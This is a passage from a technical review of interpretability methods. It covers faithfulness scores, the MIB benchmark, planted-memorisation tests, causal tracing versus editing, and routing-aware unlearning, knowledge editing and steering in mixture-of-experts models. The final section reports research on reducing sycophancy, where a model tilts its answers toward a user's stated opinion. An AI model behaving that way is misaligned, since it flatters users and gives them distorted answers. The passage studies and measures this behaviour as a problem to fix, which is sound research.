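Removing a selection shows whether the model needs it. Researchers can also do the opposite, keeping the selection and ablating everything else. If what remains still produces the behaviour, the selection is called faithful. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (M with only the selection − M with nothing) / (M of the full model − M with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every component is ablated. A value of 0 means that the selection recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible if the selection leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

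The result can depend entirely on the type of ablation. Suppose M = s × k, where s identifies the right name and k is active whenever the sentence calls for a name. On the clean prompt, s = 1 and k = 2, so M = 2. On the corrupted prompt, which swaps the names, s = −1 and k is still 2. The selection contains only s.

| Replacement values | M with only s | M with nothing | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
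| From the corrupted prompt (s = −1, k = 2) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Mean over the task's prompts (s = 0, k = 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean over general text (s = 0, k = 0.1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selected components are enough to choose between two names, but not to make the model produce a name. Replacement values from the task's own prompts already lead the model to produce a name, so ablating with them tests only the choice between names. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of ablation. An average faithfulness of 1 can also mislead, since it could come from scores of 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good average hid failures on individual inputs.

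More than one selection can be faithful. In the four-component example from the first section, a, c and d together reproduce the full value of M = 2.4, and so do b, c and d. Deleting the first set still leaves M = 1, because b takes over from a. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that deleting a selection will remove the behaviour, which needs a separate test.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

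The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues compares many methods by the faithfulness of their selections. It has four tasks: the indirect-object task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models, all dense, are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt is paired with a fixed second prompt, which supplies the replacement values when the selections are tested.

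The benchmark has two scores because some researchers want the components that improve performance and others want every component that affects it. Both scores are computed from the curve of faithfulness (f) against the share of connections kept. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. If f is 1.5 over half the range and 0.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0.5. A method with f = 1 throughout has the same CPR but a CMD of 0.

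Large selections dominate both scores because the horizontal scale is linear. The largest selection short of the whole model has 50 per cent of the connections, and the calculation joins the points with straight lines. If a method recovers nothing until it keeps every connection, the first half of the range adds 0.5 to its CMD and the second half adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Random selections scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the actual tasks. Selections with less than 1 per cent of the connections cover only a hundredth of the range, so the order of the highest-ranked components barely affects either score.

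Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified. Here the score is the AUROC, the probability that a connection from the circuit ranks above one from outside it. Random ranking should give about 0.5. The table shows this score and the CMD for the three settings in which they could run every method:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) |
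|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
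| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A learned mask gives each connection a multiplier between 0 and 1. Training sets as many multipliers as possible to zero while keeping the model's output close to the original. Unlike the other methods in the table, this method evaluates many connections together.

Integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average across all tasks and both scores. Blending the activations did about as well on CMD but takes longer. The learned mask was competitive on CMD but did less well on CPR, which is unsurprising because its training aims to match the full model, not exceed it. It also needed too much memory for the larger models.

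Surprisingly, exact patching didn't always do best. It had the lowest CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, but did much worse than its gradient approximation in the other three columns of the table. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. Neither reason fully explains the AUROC of 0.28, since noise from too few examples would normally pull the score towards 0.5, not below it. Exact patching measures the effect of a single intervention correctly, so it is still the right check for one component. But ranking connections by their single effects may not be a reliable way to build a large selection.

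The type of ablation also affected the ranking. When attribution patching used values from the partner prompt, its CMD on GPT-2's indirect-object task was 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean values and 0.30 for optimal constants. But the evaluation also used partner-prompt values, which gave that version an advantage. AUROC doesn't depend on how the evaluation ablates components, and on that measure mean values scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and partner values 0.73. These results come from only one small model, but they suggest that the large gap in CMD is mostly due to using the same ablation for selection and evaluation.

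This benchmark may also understate how well selecting components works in practice, because it counts keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing connections. That is a reasonable way to measure the size of an explanation, but it matters less to someone who plans to edit whole experts. Integrated gradients also improved component selection, lowering the CMD from 0.38 to 0.27 on GPT-2's indirect-object task.

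### What the later competition changed

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for selecting connections, and the organisers evaluated the methods on private test data.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, and their best entry averaged the scores from plain attribution patching, the two versions with integrated gradients, and a learned mask that started from gradient scores. On the indirect-object task, its CPR was 2.43 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for integrated gradients with blended inputs. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, CPR rose only from 1.16 to 1.19. CMD hardly changed on the indirect-object task, where the earlier methods were already close to zero. The results cover only these three settings, on the two smallest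 models.

Exact patching of connections looks better on CPR than on CMD. Arad and colleagues report a CPR for exact patching of 2.30 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and 1.21 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.20 and 0.26 for plain attribution patching. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, both methods scored 0.85. Integrated gradients with blended inputs beat exact patching on both Qwen-2.5 tasks.

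Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, so success on GPT-2 is weak evidence that a method will work on other models. Results also varied for attribution patching of components with integrated gradients. Its CPR was only 0.29 on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 but 1.87 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, the best of any method.

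The competition therefore supports combining methods, but it didn't overturn the original ranking. Gradient scores were part of the best entries.

### Planted and memorised text

An earlier comparison, *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024), tested whether methods could find the neurons behind a memorised text. It used one test with a known answer and one without.

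To create a known answer, they took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose 0.1 or 1 per cent of the feed-forward neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then scored each method on recall, the share of the trained neurons that it selected.

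The other test used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, with 505 sequences for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. For each sequence, the researchers set the selected neurons to zero and counted how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also tested the model on the other memorised sequences to see whether the neurons were specific to that sequence.

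The five methods were zero ablation of one neuron at a time, activation size multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector, integrated gradients, and two learned masks, Slimming and Hard Concrete, from pruning research. Hard Concrete pushes the mask's multipliers towards exactly 0 or 1, which makes training more like the final test, where each neuron is either on or off.

The table shows the results when 0.1 per cent of neurons were planted and the methods selected 0.1 per cent of each layer. The last two columns show the effect of removing 0.5 per cent of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

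| Method | Recall, GPT-2 small | Recall, Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy lost on the target text, Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 48.5% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 48.3% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Zero ablation | 54.1% | 16.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 18.0% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Activation size | 11.1% | 21.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
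| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Chang and colleagues rank the learned masks first, zero ablation and integrated gradients roughly equal second, and activation size last. With the Bonferroni correction, the masks beat integrated gradients in 47 of 48 comparisons on planted text and in 11 of 12 on removal. This is probably because a mask is trained on many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron separately. Separate scoring may also explain why exact patching had poor CMD scores on Qwen-2.5 in MIB.

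Activation size's last-place ranking is less secure. Although it only measures use, it beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models at every cut-off when 0.1 per cent of neurons were planted. In Pythia-6.9B, its recall was 34.0 per cent, against 29.3 per cent for integrated gradients, and 59.5 against 39.6 per cent when the methods could select five times as many neurons. It ranked last mainly because of its results in GPT-2 and at the tighter cut-offs when more neurons were planted.

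All the methods selected neurons that also mattered for other memorised texts. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons found for one postal address damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. Removal alone can't show whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts.

Integrated gradients removed less of the target text than Hard Concrete in the table, so it's fairer to judge their apparent advantage in specificity where both methods did similar damage to the target. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1 per cent of neurons with Hard Concrete caused drops of 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts. Removing 0.5 per cent with integrated gradients caused drops of 32.3 and 4.9, so the advantage disappears. In Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison still slightly favours integrated gradients.

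Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use every planted neuron, in which case missing one isn't a mistake. They also note that their removal test uses only zero ablation. Both tests cover only feed-forward neurons, so they can't show whether attention heads contribute to the memorisation.

### Planting at the level of single weights

It's hard to obtain a known answer without planting one. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one attribution method's selection as the correct answer is circular, because it measures only how far other methods agree with that one. They therefore planted the personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, while also training the models on ordinary text to preserve their general abilities.

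The researchers divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then ran three unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget particular information, and checked whether each mainly changed the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. A method given the locations of those weights scored 0.915.

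This result concerns single weights, so it doesn't show that the methods failed to find the right components. The weights of the three groups to be forgotten, out of six, made up 15 per cent of the eligible total and were scattered at random. Nearly every attention head and neuron in the eligible layers contained about the same share of them, so no selection of whole components could score much above 0.5. Two of the methods edit only certain components, and they were no more precise when Boglioni and colleagues looked only inside those components. Chang and colleagues' older test is still more relevant to choosing neurons, because they planted text in whole output vectors.

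### Stability across samples

A selection can also change because a score varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose connection A has an average score of 0.30 and connection B an average of 0.05, both with a standard deviation of 1 across 100 prompts. Each average then has a standard error of 0.10. On a new sample of the same size, A would have a negative average about once in 700 tries, while B would have one about 31 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to tell whether B supports the behaviour or suppresses it.

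Bootstrapping estimates this uncertainty without new data. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100 many times, allowing repeats within each draw, and recomputes the average each time. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, Nikankin and colleagues found that the integrated-gradients scores of some connections changed sign from sample to sample. They removed these unstable connections and adjusted the balance between positive and high-magnitude ones. Their entry had some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary integrated gradients with blended inputs. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few for this approach.

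Removing unstable connections is safest when the instability is only noise. But a connection might raise M on one type of prompt and lower it on another, so its average score is a poor guide to its effect on either. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives a likely example. He scored more than 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each number. He then linked any two kinds whose scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.6, which produced roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A researcher who doesn't control the mix of addition problems could therefore get a different ranking from each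 sample.

Even a consistent difference between selections doesn't always mean a different computation. In the earlier copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits for rare words with circuits for common ones, making 75 selections with a search based on exact patching. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections. But connections found for one frequency range also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

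Finding no difference is convincing only if the method could have found one. The method was therefore tested on small models trained on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and answering from memory under another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method being tested detected the difference in those six.

Keeping only the connections that appear in most runs, as recommended, could drop both members of a duplicate pair. If a and b are duplicates, a search that discards one of them might keep each in only about half the runs. Measuring the faithfulness of the final selection would reveal the loss.

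### The missing test of routing statistics

None of these benchmarks includes an MoE model or tests a routing statistic, so they can't show how routing statistics compare with ablation and gradients. The nearest equivalents are activation size, which Chang and colleagues tested, and MIB's information flow routes method, which scores a connection by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input. That method generally did worse than gradients but usually better than random selection. Neither score involves a router choosing between experts, so the results may not carry over to routing statistics.

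Planting text in a few randomly chosen experts would give a fair comparison of all three methods only if the researcher also trained the router. If the researcher trained only the experts in one layer and left the router unchanged, the routing in that layer would be exactly the same before and after planting, so a routing count could find the planted experts only by luck. But training the router might teach it to send the planted text to those experts far more consistently than ordinary training would, which would make the test too easy for routing counts. The researcher would therefore need to train the router on the planted text and ordinary text together, and check that the planted experts' routing frequencies stay within the usual range.

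## Whether the component found is the right one to edit

A set of components can pass every test in the previous section and still be a poor place to edit the model. Localisation identifies the components that a behaviour depends on in the unedited model. Editing requires components that can be changed to produce a different behaviour without disturbing much else, and these may not be the same components.

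Suppose two layers each multiply an input by a weight and add the result to the behaviour metric M. M is now 3, and the researcher wants to lower it to −1.

| | Weight | Input | Contribution to M | Change in weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| Layer 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Ablating layer 5 removes the whole effect and ablating layer 20 changes nothing, so a search for the source of the behaviour finds layer 5. But editing layer 20 requires a weight change only half as large, because its input is larger and so each unit of weight has more effect. After the edit, layer 20 contributes −4, which outweighs what layer 5 adds. Side effects depend on how often other text produces the same input.

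### Causal tracing and editing success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this gap exists in a real model. At the time, two well-known methods for rewriting facts, ROME and MEMIT, changed feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers because causal tracing had shown large average effects there. Causal tracing is the denoising procedure that Lu and colleagues later applied to experts.

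Hase and colleagues used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact they took two measurements at each of nine layers:

1. They added noise to the subject, restored the outputs of five adjacent feed-forward blocks at one token, and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. The largest share at any token was the layer's tracing effect.
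2. They used ROME to change one weight matrix in the layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. The rewrite score was the rise in that answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, as they should be if editing works best where the model stores a fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers still changed them.

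Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less dramatic than they look. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7 per cent probably reflects little more than failed edits in the last layer. Success hardly varied across the other layers, so causal tracing had little variation to predict there.

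But the result also held where editing was harder. Hase and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five with a limit on how far any weight could move. They applied these four methods to five problems: inserting a false answer, restoring the answer the model gave to the noised prompt, erasing the true answer, strengthening the true answer, and making the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with the last problem, which has little practical use but closely resembles causal tracing. Results were similar with a second model, a second dataset, and zero ablation in place of tracing.

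Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. An edit elsewhere can override what those layers add to the running total, as in the example with layers 5 and 20. They see a problem with this explanation, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, so they would expect the location of an edit to matter.

Causal tracing may still have narrowed the search by drawing attention to feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiment does rule out using a fact's own tracing result to choose the layer for editing that fact. It also weakens the common practice of confirming a localisation with a successful edit. If edits succeed at nearly every layer, success at the selected one is no evidence that the selection was right.

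### Three localisation methods and an editing sweep

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the comparison on masked diffusion models. Most language models write from left to right, but these start with an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. Park and Jo compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of the same size.

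Causal tracing and activation-times-gradient attribution both identified the early and middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, and switching off feed-forward blocks confirmed the range of layers. Causal tracing also found a second site near the answer, mostly in the attention blocks of the upper layers. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models than in their left-to-right counterparts, even for facts that both models predicted equally well.

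Park and Jo then measured editing success directly. They used a version of MEMIT to edit 500 facts at once and varied the token position and the range of layers. In both diffusion models, editing worked best at the subject's last token, nearly as well at its first token, and much worse after the subject. It succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best range partly overlapped with the traced one. They therefore chose the layers for their later experiments from the editing results.

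This agrees better with Hase and colleagues than it might seem to, because Park and Jo averaged over many facts and edited them all in the same layers, so their result concerns the general region where editing works. Hase and colleagues found that differences between individual facts don't predict the best layer to edit for each one. A localisation method can therefore identify the right region without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

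Editing the right location didn't guarantee success. One-token answers were about as easy to change in the diffusion models as in the others, but success fell much more steeply in the diffusion models as the new answer got longer. This happened because Park and Jo had optimised the edit with every answer token blank, whereas a diffusion model writing "Inter Miami" passes through a state in which one word is already filled in. Including such states in the optimisation restored most of the lost performance without changing where the edit was made.

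### What an expert can learn from

In an MoE model, the router limits which experts an edit can change. Let θ be the parameters of expert i. In the layer's output at token t, yₜ = Σ gⱼ(xₜ) Eⱼ(xₜ), only the term for expert i contains θ. The gate weight doesn't depend on θ, because the router computes it from xₜ before the expert runs. The slope of the output with respect to the expert's parameters is therefore

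∂yₜ/∂θ = gᵢ(xₜ) ∂Eᵢ(xₜ)/∂θ.

Let δₜ be the slope of the loss L with respect to yₜ, or the output error. The backward pass supplies it, and it includes the effects of all the later layers as long as their routers keep the same selections. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂θ = Σₜ gᵢ(xₜ) [∂Eᵢ(xₜ)/∂θ]ᵀ δₜ.

Each token's contribution to an expert's gradient is the expert's gate weight multiplied by the output error passed back through the expert. The gate weight counts as zero where the router doesn't select the expert, so an expert that no target token reaches has a gradient of zero. Training on those tokens can't change the expert unless the router starts to select it. A shared expert gets a gradient from every token.

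The sum also shows why usage might matter for retraining. In the earlier example, expert A had a gate mass of 0.06 and expert B had 0.008. If the error passed back through each expert were the same at every token, A's gradient would be 7.5 times as large as B's. The gate weight also scales what the changed expert contributes to the output, so for a single token, the effect of a plain gradient step is proportional to the square of the gate weight. The same step changes the layer's output 16 times as much through an expert with a gate weight of 0.4 as through one with 0.1.

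The duplicates a and b in the four-component example had ablation scores of zero because each could replace the other, but either could still be trained to produce a new output. Routing statistics may therefore be more useful for choosing which component to retrain than which to remove.

This argument rests on the formula and is untested, and it has several weak points. Errors from different tokens can cancel, leaving a heavily used expert with almost no gradient. Adam, a very common training algorithm, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so an expert with small gradients may change nearly as fast as one with large gradients. An expert used heavily on the target data may be used just as heavily on ordinary text, in which case retraining it could damage many of the model's other behaviours. A researcher with enough compute for a backward pass can calculate the gradient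 itself, which already includes the gate weights.

A direct test would retrain equal numbers of experts chosen by routing counts, by ablation and at random. None of the studies of unlearning, knowledge editing and steering below makes that comparison.

### Unlearning: retraining the busiest experts

Unlearning methods usually raise the loss on the data to forget while keeping the loss low on other data, the retained data. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point out that routing can upset this balance inside individual experts. Separating the gradient into how often the router selects an expert and the average gradient when it does, they obtain

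gradient = −p_f × (average gradient on forget tokens) + λ p_r × (average gradient on retained tokens),

where p_f and p_r are the expert's routing frequencies on the two datasets and λ sets the weight of the retained data.

Suppose an expert has p_f = 0.30 and p_r = 0.02, and the two average gradients are equally large. With λ = 1, the push to forget is 15 times as strong as the protection. No single λ suits both this expert and one with a frequency of 0.10 on each dataset, because raising λ to 15 would balance the first but make the protection 15 times as strong as the push to forget for the second.

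Their method, TRACE, has two parts:

1. **Selection.** Compute every expert's routing frequency on the forget data and keep the outliers, meaning those at least 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile. If the quartiles are 0.03 and 0.08, the threshold is 0.08 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.155. Only the selected experts change during training.
2. **Protection.** Give extra weight to retained tokens that use the selected experts, so that each expert's weighted frequency on retained data moves towards its frequency on forget data. In the example above, a full match would need a weight of 15 on the tokens that use the first expert.

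The selection uses raw frequency on the forget data rather than a contrast score, so it can include experts that are used heavily on all text. The second part partly compensates for this, because such experts already receive plenty of protection.

Xie and colleagues tested TRACE on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics in biology and cybersecurity, with Wikipedia text as the retained data. Successful forgetting brings accuracy down to the chance level of 25 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU should stay where it was. The table gives both in per cent:

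| | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Unlearning without selection | 25.6 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| SEUF | 26.1 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
| ESFT | 28.3 | 53.2 | 24.9 | 51.0 |
| TRACE, selection only | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| TRACE, both parts | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

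Most of the benefit came from restricting training to a few experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this alone raised MMLU accuracy from 23.0 to 57.3 per cent, and protection added less than one percentage point.

Xie and colleagues compared other selection rules, but these also rely on the router. SEUF selects the single expert with the highest average router score on the forget data and trains it together with its router. ESFT takes the highest-scoring experts in each layer until their scores add up to a set total. The three rules select different numbers of experts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each rule ranks them. Without a comparison against random or less-used experts, it's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right experts and how much from leaving most of the model unchanged.

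The second part, protection, mattered more in a test on the Harry Potter books with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scores in this test measure how closely the model's answers match reference answers. Selection alone lowered the score on the books from 45.8 to 7.4, but it also lowered the score on retained material about the same fictional world from 62.5 to 55.2. With protection, the model scored 10.7 on the books and 66.0 on the retained material. The score on the retained material was higher than the original model's because the model also learned from training on the retained data.

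Better retained data can have a similar effect to the reweighting. On WMDP, ordinary unlearning with retained biology and cybersecurity texts did about as well as TRACE with Wikipedia text, presumably because the biology and cybersecurity texts are routed to many of the same experts as the forget data.

### Routing shifts during unlearning

The derivation above assumed that routing stays the same, but training can change it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that unlearning often changes the router instead of the experts that hold the relevant knowledge. A router is a single matrix, so changing it to send the forget data to other experts is easier than changing the experts themselves. The knowledge then remains in the weights of experts that the model no longer uses for that data.

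Zhu and colleagues measured how unlearning changed routing on retained data, using the Jaccard similarity between the experts selected before and after. With four common unlearning methods on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, the similarity fell to between 0.21 and 0.45. For a model that selects eight experts per token, this means only about three to five stayed the same.

Their remedy limits how the router can change. On each retained token, the router's scores for the experts it originally selected must stay the same. Scores for the other experts may change, but not enough to bring them into the top k. A second version runs unlearning without this constraint, then adjusts each router to restore the original scores on retained data. The table shows the results for one unlearning method, RMU. Accuracy on the forget questions was between 0.24 and 0.28 in every row.

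| Router | Accuracy on retained material | Routing similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Weights frozen | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Limited during training | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Corrected after training | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Freezing the router's weights hardly helped. A router's choice also depends on its input, which changes when the experts in earlier layers change. TRACE also leaves the routers' weights unchanged, so the routers' choices may shift for the same reason, although TRACE changes far fewer experts than the frozen-router test did.

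Stable routing doesn't fully determine how much a model retains. With NPO and no limits on the router, accuracy on retained material was 0.48 at a routing similarity of 0.45. SEUF combined with a different method reached a similarity of 0.90 but an accuracy of only 0.44, although the NPO model had also forgotten somewhat less, which makes retention easier. Limits that are too strict can also hinder forgetting. When Zhu and colleagues kept every router score fixed on the retained data, including the scores of unselected experts, accuracy on the forget questions stayed at 0.38, well above chance.

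### Knowledge editing: changing the experts that a fact reaches

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, extend the approach of ROME and MEMIT to MoE models. They don't search for the experts that store a fact. Instead they fix the layers in advance (3 to 7 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 5 in GPT-OSS-20B) and change whichever experts the router selects there for the fact. The edit has three steps:

1. Find an output for the layer that would make the model give the new answer.
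2. Adjust one expert at a time, with the others held fixed, until their weighted outputs add up to roughly that output.
3. Restrict each adjustment so that it has almost no effect on the expert's output for other text, using 100,000 samples to determine which directions such text uses.

For a single fact, leaving out the restriction, the adjustment to an expert's output matrix is

Δ = g r kᵀ / (g²‖k‖² + λ),

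where g is the gate weight, r is the error that the other experts leave, k is the vector of the expert's neuron activations and λ limits the size of the change. The numerator has the same form as the training gradient: gate weight, error and activation. With r, λ and the length of k all equal to 1, an expert with a gate weight of 0.4 corrects 13.8 per cent of the error, and one with a gate weight of 0.1 corrects 1.0 per cent. The method therefore gives most of the work to the experts the router favours, but only because they have more influence on the output. No measurement shows that they held the old fact.

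After 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50, Qwen3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99.3 per cent of the edited prompts and 94.1 per cent of paraphrases. On related prompts that should not have changed, the score fell from 84.5 per cent before editing to 81.0 per cent. UnKE, the best alternative on edited prompts, scored 89.3, 82.9 and 48.2 per cent on the same three measures. In GPT-OSS-20B, the method scored 44.1 per cent on paraphrases, compared with 58.4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

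Gu and colleagues didn't compare selection rules, and the methods in their main test differ in both where and how they edit. For Qwen3, fine-tuning changed layer 30, UnKE changed layer 7, and AdaLoRA changed every layer, so we can't tell from the results whether layers 3 to 7 were a good choice.

The edits also changed routing in later layers. If an edit adds a vector v to the running total and nothing alters v before the next router, that router's score for expert n changes by the dot product of v with that expert's row in the router's matrix. When the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have nearly equal scores, a small difference between their dot products can swap them. The newly selected expert produces a different output, which affects the next router, and so on through the network.

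To measure this, Gu and colleagues restricted all the methods to layer 7 or below and compared selections in layers 11 to 40 before and after 1,000 edits. The ranges cover three groups of layers:

| Method | Routing similarity, edited facts | Routing similarity, other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24–30% | 25–31% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 47–54% | 49–53% |
| AdaLoRA | 17–27% | 16–27% |
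| UnKE | 44–52% | 42–50% |
| MoEEdit without step 3 | 73–74% | 73–74% |
| MoEEdit | 87–90% | 87–90% |

The edits shifted routing for other facts as much as for the facts they targeted. A similarity of 88 per cent means that, on average, about half an expert out of eight changes per token, while at 27 per cent only three or four of the original eight remain.

Step 3 clearly stabilises routing, but this may not explain the better edits, because the methods also differ in other ways. The shift in routing also means that expert scores from the original model may no longer apply, even in layers that the first edit didn't touch, so a researcher who wants to edit the model again should recompute them.

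### Steering: changing activations instead of weights

The third kind of edit leaves all the weights alone. *THESIS-MoE* tries to reduce sycophancy by changing activations in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite. Each multiple-choice question comes in two versions, one in which the user states an opinion and one without it. The metric, called the belief push, is

(logit of the agreeing answer − logit of the other answer, with the opinion) − (the same difference without it).

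If the difference is 1.5 with the opinion and 0.2 without it, the belief push is 1.3. The target is a belief push of zero, because an answer that agrees with the user isn't sycophantic if the model would have given it anyway.

Selection is much stricter than in TRACE or MoEEdit. A component must pass two tests by a wider margin than others of its type, without harm to the model's other abilities. First, its activations must distinguish the two versions of a question better than when the labels are shuffled. Second, swapping its activations between the versions must change the belief push in both directions, which shows that the component is to some degree both necessary and sufficient.

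| Components selected | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Attention heads | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| MoE blocks | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Routed experts | 5 | 0 | 6 |

All the experts the search found are in the middle and later layers. It found no routed experts linked to sycophancy in Qwen1.5-MoE, but that model also has shared experts, which a comparison of routing can't detect. Its sycophancy may depend on those shared experts, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

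The study then compares ways of steering at the selected components. Let d be the average difference in a component's output between the two versions. Constant subtraction subtracts the same multiple of d for every input, while conditional subtraction removes only what the current output contains in that direction. Suppose d has length 2, and the output measures 2.1 along it for one question and 0.1 for another. Constant subtraction turns these into 0.1 and −1.9, which badly distorts the second output, while conditional subtraction turns both into 0. A third method trains gates that set how much to remove based on the activation.

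The table gives the share of the belief push that each method removed, followed by accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and on MMLU as percentages of the original accuracy:

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42 / 72 / 92 | 31 / 65 / 93 | 38 / 75 / 99 |
| Conditional subtraction | 77 / 100 / 86 | 87 / 92 / 85 | 60 / 103 / 80 |
| Trained gates | 90 / 115 / 82 | 63 / 111 / 85 | 32 / 115 / 89 |

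When both methods subtracted the same direction from the same components, conditional subtraction removed far more of the belief push than constant subtraction and preserved more accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test. But constant subtraction preserved more accuracy on MMLU in all three models, so the advantage on GSM8K didn't extend to every test. Conditional subtraction also lowered Granite's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions to 66 per cent of its original value.

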